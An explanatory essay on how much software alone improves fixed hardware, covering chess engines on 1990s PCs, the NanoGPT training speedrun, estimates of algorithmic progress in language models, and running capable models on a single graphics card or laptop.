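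Even if computers had not improved after 2017, people could have trained the network, since a thousand desktops from that year would produce those evaluations in little more than a day and graphics chips already existed. With only 486s, the same training would have been hopeless. Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge that needed more computing than the old engine's makers could have bought, which rules out the network for an engine of the 1990s.

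Stockfish versions 8 to 11 account for 24% of the ten-year gain in the fastest games and 37% in the slowest. These figures are a strict minimum for the software's own contribution because they leave out everything from version 12 onwards. The true share is higher, since programmers also kept improving the search after 2020. But even the older gains used some outside computing, because volunteers lend Stockfish their computers to test proposed changes in thousands of games.

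In Go, training a network on other hardware can make a large difference. According to a reply to Christiano's post, the engine KataGo, using a trained network on one processor core with almost no search, reaches the rank of a strong amateur (5 dan) on a Go server. Older Go programs could not reach that rank even on large computing clusters.

Endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left, are an outside resource that adds less strength. Tables for up to six pieces added 16 points to Stockfish 11 but only 3 to Stockfish 15. Hippke estimates that seven-piece tables, which take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 points.

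### Real 486s and missing memory

Hippke slowed down a modern processor instead of using an old one. An old processor has less cache, slower memory and fewer kinds of instruction, so the same program may run worse on it than on a modern processor slowed to the same general speed.

Some enthusiasts have run Stockfish on real old machines. *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2017) describes how hammerklavier got Stockfish 6 to run on several of them after more than two years of failed attempts. Later versions would not compile with the old tools. A 75 MHz Pentium examined 6,200 to 7,400 positions a second, in line with the speed Hippke used, and a 133 MHz version of the 486 managed 1,400 to 2,000. At three minutes per move, even the 486 would examine at least 250,000 positions, three times what Stockfish 8 needs for a rating of 2850 in Hippke's table. These speeds support the claim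 that a home computer of the mid-1990s was fast enough, although nobody in the thread measured the program's rating in games.

Memory has a fairly small effect on playing strength. Engines store positions they have already examined to avoid searching them again. When Stockfish's developers cut this store from 64 megabytes to 4 in one-minute games, version 15.1 lost about 20 points, and with 1 megabyte it lost 48. In four-minute games, a cut from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered its rating by 95 points. These losses are small compared with the hundreds of points that separate old engines from new ones.

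The neural network is a bigger problem because all of it has to fit in memory. In 2020 it took up about 20 megabytes, while a typical 486 had 4 to 8. Later in the same thread, Zenmastur thought an unusually well-equipped machine of the time could have held it. The network's speed also depends on modern vector instructions, which a 486 lacks. Hippke found that Leela, which relies on a network even more heavily, needed about twice the computing that Stockfish 8 did to reach a rating of 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium.

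A network designed for a 486 might do better. One participant in the thread suggested shrinking the network to suit the machine, much as the designers of MCUNet later did for microcontrollers. Programmers could also rewrite the search code to suit the 486's instruction set, which Hippke guesses might make the search a few times faster. Stockfish's developers have had no reason to do either, since they tune the engine to win on modern computers.

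All these tests therefore give only a lower bound on how much better software could make the old machines play. Hippke suspects that the total gain on such slow hardware will stay below a factor of 1,000, because an engine can do only so much with so few operations. That is plausible, but matches can't confirm it because they only compare existing programs.

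## How much faster can a language model be trained on the same chips?

Stockfish's neural network made an old desktop stronger at chess, but people had to train the network first, and better software can speed up training too. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight chips of the same type. They publish their code and running times, so the contest gives an unusually clear view of how much software alone can speed up training.

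### Tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It gives a probability to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are random at first, so its predictions are useless. After each batch of text, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow and changes every weight slightly to make those tokens more probable.

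The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

A token to which the model assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.61. The contest's target loss of 3.28 means a geometric mean probability of e^(−3.28), or 3.8%, which is about the same uncertainty as a choice among 27 equally likely tokens.

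A common rule of thumb for the computing involved is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 124 million weights on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Programmers can make training faster by getting the model to learn from fewer tokens, doing less arithmetic per token, or running the arithmetic faster. The first two are algorithmic gains.

### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

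The contest, called the NanoGPT speedrun, began with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a loss of 3.28 on a reserved part of FineWeb, a collection of web text. They may change almost anything except the stream of text. Because results vary from run to run, they must repeat the training enough times to show that the average loss meets the target. The measured time excludes compilation, which took about five minutes in early 2025.

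| Date | Training time | Speedup since May 2024 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | Karpathy's program |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | 3.0 | More modern network design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9 | Longer texts with selective attention |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15 | Several smaller changes |
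| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31 | Dozens of smaller changes |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 | Several large changes at once |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 | Hints from a lookup table |

The latest record cut training time by more than all the others since January 2025 combined. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, set it by using the server's CPUs, which earlier entrants had left mostly idle, much as early PlayStation 2 games underused the console's VU0 coprocessor. The CPUs build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. After "If you prick us, do we not", for example, the table can supply "bleed" even if the model wasn't trained on *The Merchant of Venice*. On a handful of such passages, a model without hints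 had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss was 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes.

The machine and the target are unchanged, so this is a real speedup at the contest's task. But the table draws on about 50 times as much text as the January 2025 model was trained on, and the new model reaches the target partly by looking things up. Lookups should help less on problems whose answers appear in no existing text, so the 68-fold speedup up to the previous record is a safer measure of progress in training methods.

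### How the changes save time

Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how to change the weights after each batch. For each matrix of weights, it starts from a matrix of changes that would lower the loss. Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and a few strong ones tend to dominate. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal so that the model also learns from the weak patterns. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, for instance, would all end up between about 0.7 and 1.1. Making them exactly equal would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which the chips do quickly. Jordan estimates that Muon makes the model learn about 1.5 times as much from each token and adds less than 2% to the running time. Its first version and an improved one a week later cut the record from 31.4 to 22.3 minutes.

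Other gains came from changes to attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones to determine which matter. Karpathy's program cut the text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, so a token near the start of a piece could be compared with only a few others. In November 2024 an entrant reduced the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by switching to pieces of about 64,000 tokens and using a library that calculates only the comparisons a programmer specifies. Five days later, another entrant saved a further 22 seconds by starting with a short attention window, which is the maximum distance between compared tokens, and widening it during training. The window could start short because comparing tokens a thousand apart helps little before the model has learned which words go together.

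By late 2025, training runs started with a window of 128 tokens in eight of the model's ten attention layers and 384 in the other two. Each token therefore needed at most 1,792 comparisons at that stage, while ten layers with windows of 1,024 would need up to 10,240. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that adjusting the windows this way saved about four seconds.

Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and it has half as much data to move. The 8-bit numbers are much less exact, so programmers must find out which parts of the model can tolerate the rounding. In January 2025 they used 8-bit numbers for the last layer, which scores every possible next token. Together with two other changes, this cut the training time from 204 seconds to 188.5. In 2026 programmers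 set a record by extending 8-bit arithmetic to more of the network and making other changes, which cut the time from 73.8 seconds to 67.8.

Entrants also changed the batch size, which is how much text the model reads before each adjustment of its weights. A larger batch gives a more accurate adjustment but takes longer. Early in training, even a rough adjustment usually improves the model, so small batches allow more progress per token, but accuracy matters more later. A schedule that raised the batch size in three stages saved 2.7 seconds out of 134.9.

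Some savings depend on hardware details that nobody had planned for. The model uses a small set of adjustable numbers to control how strongly its parts connect. Padding this set to 64 numbers made training about 1.5 seconds faster than using 56 or 72, possibly because each of the eight chips then handles exactly eight of them. Such a trick helps in a two-minute race but is unlikely to matter elsewhere.

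### Old ideas, fewer tokens

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0 and invented ideas by 1.6. These factors multiply to the total speedup of about 31, allowing for rounding. Invented ideas contributed only about a seventh of that total on a logarithmic scale.

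Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up. Karpathy's program reproduced a design from 2019, and entrants added improvements that other researchers had published since, much as CPLEX's programmers worked through a backlog of old theorems in 1998. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. (Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person.) Progress slowed once the backlog had shrunk. Training time fell 15-fold in the first eight months but only 2.1-fold in the next fourteen.

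The early speedup came almost entirely from the model learning more per token. Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens, and the three-minute version needed 0.73 billion, or 13.7 times fewer. Throughput rose only from about 3.7 million to 4.1 million tokens per second, a factor of 1.1. Faster arithmetic helped more than this suggests, because it offset the extra work per token that additions such as Muon require.

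Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, similarly found that nearly all of the speedup in the contest up to 2026 came from needing fewer FLOP, and that everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. METR compares Gundlach's analysis with one by Parker Whitfill, which also goes back to the original GPT-2 of 2019. In both, the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 per year. Gundlach's rate rises to about 2.2 if it includes better training data, though little is known about how OpenAI used its data in 2019.

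Their totals since 2019 are much further apart. Whitfill estimates that training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware, while Gundlach estimates that it became about 75 times cheaper. Both totals include the contest's 31-fold speedup. Dividing that out leaves the gains from before the contest, which are about 23-fold in Whitfill's estimate and 2.4-fold in Gundlach's, so almost all of their disagreement is about those earlier years.

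Whitfill's total includes faster execution, such as the switch to 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention, a routine that moves less data to and from main memory. Karpathy's program already had these improvements in 2024, so the contest could not gain much from them. But the H100 did not exist in 2019, and software written before it would use its fastest circuits poorly, just as solvers from 2001 used one core of an eight-core desktop. The figure of 707 is therefore a fair measure of how much faster today's program runs on an H100 than a 2019 program would, but it overstates how much the owners of 2019 chips gained from better software.

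### GPT-2 for $73

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy calculates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 training the largest GPT-2, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. Karpathy's program nanochat now beats that model's average score on 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost $73 to rent. The cost fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold per year.

The chips changed as well, so this is not a software speedup. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the factor might break down:

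| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Faster execution | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Excluding hardware improvements, the factor is 100, or 1.9 per year. Excluding better data as well, it is only 12.5, or 1.4 per year. Byrnes offers these numbers as a plausible guess. The data probably did matter a great deal, because nanochat trained on selected educational pages, which are good preparation for tests of knowledge and reasoning, while GPT-2 trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. The NanoGPT speedrun excludes the effect of data by fixing the text and measuring only how well the model predicts it.

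### The same contest with tables

A newer contest shows that large speedups are also possible outside language. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) uses a small model that fills in missing answers in tables. For example, if a list of customers shows that some have cancelled, the model might predict which of the others will cancel. The model trains on artificial datasets until it matches a random forest, an older standard method, on 38 real tasks.

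On one Nvidia L40S chip, training time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, a speedup of 81. The model needed 22 times fewer datasets and processed each one 3.7 times faster. Faster execution contributed more here than in the language contest, probably because the first program was a weaker baseline. It was based on code written mainly to be easy to understand, handled one dataset at a time and used 32-bit numbers throughout. A single record combined rewritten attention code, a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and lower precision, for a speedup of 5.4.

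Muon also worked here, cutting the time from 74.32 minutes to 54.41 with nearly the same settings as in the language contest. The entrants' improvements also held up in longer training, so they were useful for more than reaching one easy target quickly. After about 71 minutes, the fast program scored about 0.82, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1, while the original scored 0.807 after a similar time.

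### Gains that grow with scale

Earlier estimates of progress in training were much higher. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared published models and estimated that better algorithms reduced the FLOP needed for training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5 per year. The estimate is based on how well models predict text and, as MIT CSAIL reported, did not cover tasks such as coding and mathematics.

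Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by experiment. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and measured how much each innovation reduced the computing needed. Together, these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. Estimates from other papers for innovations they had not tested added another factor of less than 10. The combined factor is therefore less than 100, at least 220 times smaller than the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues.

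Most of the gap comes from scale-dependent gains. Suppose a new algorithm saves a factor of

gain = 5 × (*C* / 10¹⁸)^0.25

where *C* is the number of FLOP used in training. (The numbers are only an illustration.) At 10¹⁸ FLOP, about the scale of the NanoGPT speedrun, the new algorithm is 5 times as efficient as the old one. At 10²⁶ FLOP it is 500 times as efficient, though nobody has changed a line of code.

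The most important real example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Another is the Chinchilla rule of 2022, which corrected earlier advice on how to divide computing between a larger model and more text. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the research, attributes most of the past decade's gains to scale-dependent innovations and suggests that some apparent progress in algorithms may come from growth in computing.

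This matters a great deal for a fixed platform, because its owner can increase *C* only by training for longer or using the chips more fully. In the example, training for ten times as long would raise the gain from 5 to about 9, while the companies that bought more chips reached a gain of 500. For models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, Gundlach estimates a total gain of 155 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 1.58 per year. This is close to the 1.6 from the NanoGPT speedrun, although Gundlach's figure comes from experiments with older algorithms and the speedrun's comes from a race on modern chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that scale dependence is weak evidence against using past progress to predict future progress.

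### How much of it is really algorithmic?

Byrnes is more sceptical. He thinks better learning algorithms have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% per year, not counting the Transformer itself and the choice of good settings for it. He estimates a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, less than 1.5 for five smaller innovations together, and perhaps 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

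He agrees that faster execution can save a lot, perhaps a factor of 20 over a hasty first version and 3 over a decent one. But these savings can't keep growing exponentially, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit. He also suspects double counting in high estimates, such as the guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of 4-fold progress per year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore it to 60%, they may report a gain of 1.5. Anyone who adds that gain after already counting all the new chips at 60% utilisation would count the same improvement twice.

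The speedrun's 13.7-fold fall in tokens over eight months only partly conflicts with Byrnes's limit of 10. Entrants started from a 2019 design and tuned everything for one model size, one body of text and one target loss, while Byrnes is estimating improvements that work across many models. Even so, a limit of 10 is hard to defend for small models now that the contest has reached a speedup of 68 without Brunborg's hints. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models.

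A reader objected that the original version of his essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, left out the training that comes after the main phase. In this later training, a model learns from worked examples, human ratings or answers that a program can check. It can let a small model match a larger one that has not had it, so it saves computing too. That saving would not show up in the speedrun or in any other measure based only on predicting web text.

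Estimates based on capability can be far higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. Its two main estimates are 16-fold and 60-fold per year, and its forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. One reply points out that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people think used far more computing than they needed. Later developers could match them with much less computing without having found much that was new. The estimate may well describe how fast rivals catch up, but it is a poor measure of how fast the best algorithms improve.

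### From 124 million weights to a frontier model

The speedrun's model has 124 million weights, while DeepSeek-V3, a model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion, more than 5,000 times as many. METR (2026) warns that the speedrun is far smaller than any frontier training run, although the methods are similar. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's tricks probably won't work at large scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

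One early test suggests that much of the gain carries over to somewhat larger models. Jordan enlarged the model in the program of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion weights, 12 times the original size. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, cost $233. Karpathy's program of the time cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. For the small model, the records set that day were 3.4 and 3.75 times faster than the starting program, so roughly 70% of the gain carried over on a logarithmic scale. But this was a single test of an early version, and entrants have since added many changes that suit only the small model.

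Muon has spread much further. According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it. A mistake at their scale would have been expensive, so they had good reason to check that it saved money. Even one widely useful invention from 77 records can be worthwhile, because a laboratory can test hundreds of ideas in three-minute runs for the price of one test on a large model.

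Other methods have worked directly on larger models. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a method that merges neighbouring tokens into groups for the first phase of training and then returns to single tokens. The grouping lets the model get through more text in the same time. On a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for each token, the method reached a lower loss than ordinary training in 40% of the time. This one change to the training program made training 2.5 times as fast on a model about 80 times the size of the speedrun's.

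Comparisons between frontier models are much less controlled. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's savings came from a mixture-of-experts design, a more efficient form of attention and low-precision arithmetic. The most effective of these work best at large scale, so the speedrun would tend to underrate them. But the 11-fold difference does not isolate the speedup from better software, because the two companies trained different models on different data, and Meta's took an unusually large amount of computing to train.

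## How capable a model can the same chip run, year after year?

A developer trains a language model once, but people may run it for years, often on much smaller machines. Producing one answer takes far less arithmetic than training, so the limit is usually the chip's memory, which has to be large enough to hold the model and fast enough to supply the processor with weights.

### Fitting a model into 24 gigabytes

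Developers normally release a model's weights (also called parameters) as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, has 24 gigabytes of memory, which 12 billion of these weights would fill. At 8 bits per weight the card holds 24 billion, and at 4 bits it holds 48 billion.

Quantisation means storing the weights in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a program might take a group of weights between −0.8 and 0.7 and round each to the nearest tenth. A weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3. The program also records each group's step size, here 0.1, so groups of very small weights can use finer steps. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the typical loss from 4-bit weights at 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests on which good small models now reach about 46.

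The weights can't have all of the memory. For the attention step, the program also keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a store called the KV cache. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 for other software, which leaves 14.8 of the 24. It also counts 0.54 bytes for a 4-bit weight, slightly more than half a byte. The limits then become:

| Bits per weight | Weights in 24 GB (billions) | Weights after cache and software (billions) |
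|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 7 |
| 8 | 24 | 15 |
| 4 | 48 | 27 |

Long answers lower these limits. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and may produce 20,000 tokens. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the cache for that many tokens takes 16 gigabytes, leaving room for only about 11 billion 4-bit weights, though programmers can shrink the cache too.

### How bandwidth limits speed

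To produce a token, the chip has to read every weight that the model uses, and it can't start the next token until it has finished this one. For a single user,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A model with 27 billion 4-bit weights takes up 14.6 gigabytes. If the card's memory delivers roughly 1,000 gigabytes a second, the model can produce at most about 68 tokens a second. At 16 bits the limit would be about 19, even if the weights fit on the card, so quantisation makes a model faster as well as smaller.

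Real programs come fairly close to this bound. On a laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip, which has 546 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, a 70-billion-weight model reads about 40 gigabytes per token, so the bound is 13.7 tokens a second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives a practical range of 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is larger but reaches 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. It still needs memory for all 117 billion, so the design suits machines with plenty of fairly slow memory better than it suits a gaming card.

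Most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while the memory delivers weights. An H100 can perform about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but one user's token needs only two operations per weight. Batching uses this idle capacity by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token, so ten users may get nearly ten times as many tokens between them. The benefit ends when the arithmetic units are fully busy or the users' separate caches fill the memory. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that larger batches also slow each answer.

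Speculative decoding uses the same idle capacity to generate text faster for a single user. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass through its weights. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts three tokens and replaces the fourth, one pass has produced four tokens instead of one. NVIDIA reports that the method raised the output of each chip running gpt-oss-120B from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens a second, at 100 tokens a second per user. The method helps less with very large batches, which leave little arithmetic capacity idle.

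### Serving speed on unchanged chips

The best-known record of such gains is MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results under common rules. In its offline test, all the requests are available at the start. In its server test, they arrive over time and the system has to meet limits on response time. NVIDIA compares results for its GB300 chip from two rounds about six months apart, the second in April 2026:

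| Model and test | First result (tokens per second per chip) | Second result | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the company credits faster low-level routines and a better division of attention work among the chips. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a further gain of up to 1.6-fold by September 2026. NVIDIA has a reason to advertise its best cases, because it sells these chips and customers will pay more for hardware they expect to improve after purchase. The GB300 was also new in the first round, so much of the 2.77-fold gain probably came from finishing software that wasn't ready.

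Other companies report smaller gains over about the same six months. Lambda, which rents out NVIDIA chips, got up to 9% more performance from an unchanged B200 server on a small Llama model. According to The Decoder, Intel reported a gain of up to 18% on its Arc Pro B60 card.

NVIDIA reports that the H100 became up to 1.5 times faster on Llama 2 70B in the year to April 2025. The H200 has essentially the same processor, with more and faster memory. In 2024 it was 45% faster than the H100 on this model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT*. A year later, XPU.pub (2025) put its lead over the newest H100 result at only 6%. The H200's own offline result had risen by 10%, from 31,712 to 34,988 tokens a second. Better software had thus given H100 owners most of the speedup that the H200's better memory had offered.

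Patel and colleagues run their own tests continuously instead of collecting submissions. AMD's MI355X nearly doubled its output on DeepSeek-R1 in less than two months, and NVIDIA's B200 doubled its output at some response speeds in about four months. The H200 did not improve at all in four months in one standard set-up. Patel and colleagues attribute this to software that was already close to the chip's theoretical peak. AMD and NVIDIA lent machines and engineers to the project, which could inflate the gains. But NVIDIA had no reason to hold back the H200, so its flat result is credible.

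### How far one graphics card trails the frontier

Faster software lets a chip run the same model more quickly, but developers also keep releasing better models of the same size. Epoch AI measured the effect by comparing the best models of any size with the best open models (those whose weights anyone can download) that fit on one gaming card at 4 bits. It fitted a trend line to the top scores in each group and measured the average delay between the lines:

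| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, votes by users comparing answers | 12.4 |

The card changed during the period, because Epoch AI raised its size limit from 28 billion weights to 40 billion when the RTX 5090 arrived with 32 gigabytes. Its data, which end in August 2025, also allow a comparison for the older card alone. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023, and the 14-billion-weight Phi-3 Medium reached 33% ten months later. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and phi-4, with 15 billion weights, reached 57.5% in December. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% that same month, and eight months later the best model within the older card's limit still scored only 68.9%. A 32-billion-weight model had reached 74%, but only the newer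 card could hold it.

The lag is longest on LM Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the scores may understate the real lag. More recent data cover open models of any size, whose average lag is very unlikely to be longer than that of models restricted to a single card. Epoch AI found that these models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the lag in cyber capabilities was 6–7 months.

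*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* provides a longer record. Apple's most expensive laptop had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout the two years, and the best open model that could run on it at five tokens a second or more improved greatly:

| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

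The laptop's memory bandwidth rose from 400 to 614 gigabytes a second, but this made little difference to which models qualified. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, or 13 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so even the oldest laptop's bandwidth would in principle allow about 30 tokens a second. Fitting the model in memory was harder. It has 284 billion weights, which a hobbyist compressed to 80.8 gigabytes by storing most of them in about 2 bits each and the more sensitive ones in 8. The score of 47 belongs to the full-precision version, so the laptop's copy is somewhat worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes the rise from 10 to 47 as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but the index isn't scaled so that 40 points means twice the capability of 20.

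Much smaller models have almost caught up. Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, scores 46 and takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it just about fits on the older gaming card. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 39 and takes up 17 gigabytes. Both score higher than gpt-oss-120B, which needs 63 gigabytes.

### Fewer weights for the same score

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned this kind of progress into a rate. They trained a series of small reference models and estimated how the score on five standard tests rises with the number of weights. For any other model, they could then calculate how many weights a reference model would need to match it:

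density = weights a reference model would need / weights the model has

A 4-billion-weight model that performs as well as a 12-billion-weight reference model has a density of 3. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. The published version of the analysis covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grows 10.8-fold per year, so a model with 6.5 billion weights would match the previous year's best 70-billion-weight model.

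The estimate has weaknesses. Some developers include material resembling the tests in their training data, which raises a model's density without making it more useful. The team that made the estimate also develops MiniCPM, a family of small models that scores well on this measure. There is little later evidence. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tracked 99 models up to October 2026 and found that capability per unit of resources rose by 105% in 2026, after 362% in 2025. But it divides scores directly by resources and changed its tests during the tracking period, so its figures don't show whether the densing law has slowed.

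Prices are an even worse measure of what software adds to one chip. Xiao and colleagues note that the price of GPT-3.5-level output fell 267-fold in under two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold per year, but attributes this to competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained the first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 needs little compute to run partly because Meta used so much to train it. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, its training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 5 × 10²³ for the largest of the first Llama models, which had 65 billion weights.

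*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the best scores reached with a given amount of training compute, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, the limit fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. The limit rose consistently only in mathematics. Density can therefore grow quickly even when developers get little more from each unit of training compute.

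### Facts take up space

Small models can retain general methods more easily than individual facts. A model can apply one method of long division to any two numbers, but it has to store the founding year of an obscure museum separately. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that picking one year out of some 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, and cites experiments in which models stored about 2 to 4 bits of fact per weight. At that rate, a model with 27 billion weights could hold at most 7 to 14 gigabytes of facts. Extreme quantisation lowers this limit further, since a weight stored in 2 bits can hold at most 2 bits of information.

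Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, many very obscure. Across 100 open models, newer ones recalled no more than older ones of the same size, and the data clearly ruled out the improvement the densing law predicts. Some of the hardest questions are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, and Li's estimates of the sizes of unpublished models change greatly with the scoring method. The finding about progress over time is much more reliable, because it holds under every scoring method and grouping of models that critics have tried.

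Other tests also suggest that small models are less capable than large ones in some ways. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a tenfold increase in weights added 7.6 points in the Qwen3 family and 14.8 in the newer Qwen3.5, so the gap between small and large models widened. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that larger models can solve harder problems, though each added weight helps less than the one before.

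Software can make up for part of the missing knowledge by letting a model search files on a disk, much as Brunborg's training program used a lookup table. But someone has to supply the files, and a model with little knowledge of a subject may not produce useful searches.

### The larger machines behind small models

Small models also get some of their ability directly from large ones through distillation, the method Tesla used for its older cars. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while a large model can supply a probability for every possible token, or a worked solution to a problem the small model can't yet solve.

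In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model that it had trained on the output of its much larger R1, and the score rose to 62%. A graphics card that could run the old model could run the new one just as easily, but the improvement came from R1, which was too large to fit on the card. Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B, scored 59% in March 2025, so most of the gain was possible without R1, though Alibaba may have used larger models of its own.

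Xiao and colleagues found that most of the distilled or pruned models they checked were less dense than the originals. (Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least.) They suspect that developers didn't train the smaller versions for long enough. Distillation can still be useful, because a distilled model can be less dense than its teacher and still outperform every other model of its size.

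For someone who keeps an old card while everyone else buys new chips, all of this progress counts as a software gain, as Stockfish's network did on an old desktop. If nobody could buy new chips, today's data centres could still train large models and distil them into small ones. Progress would probably be slower, though, because developers could no longer keep increasing the computing they spend on each small model. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that this increase explains much of the past improvement outside mathematics.

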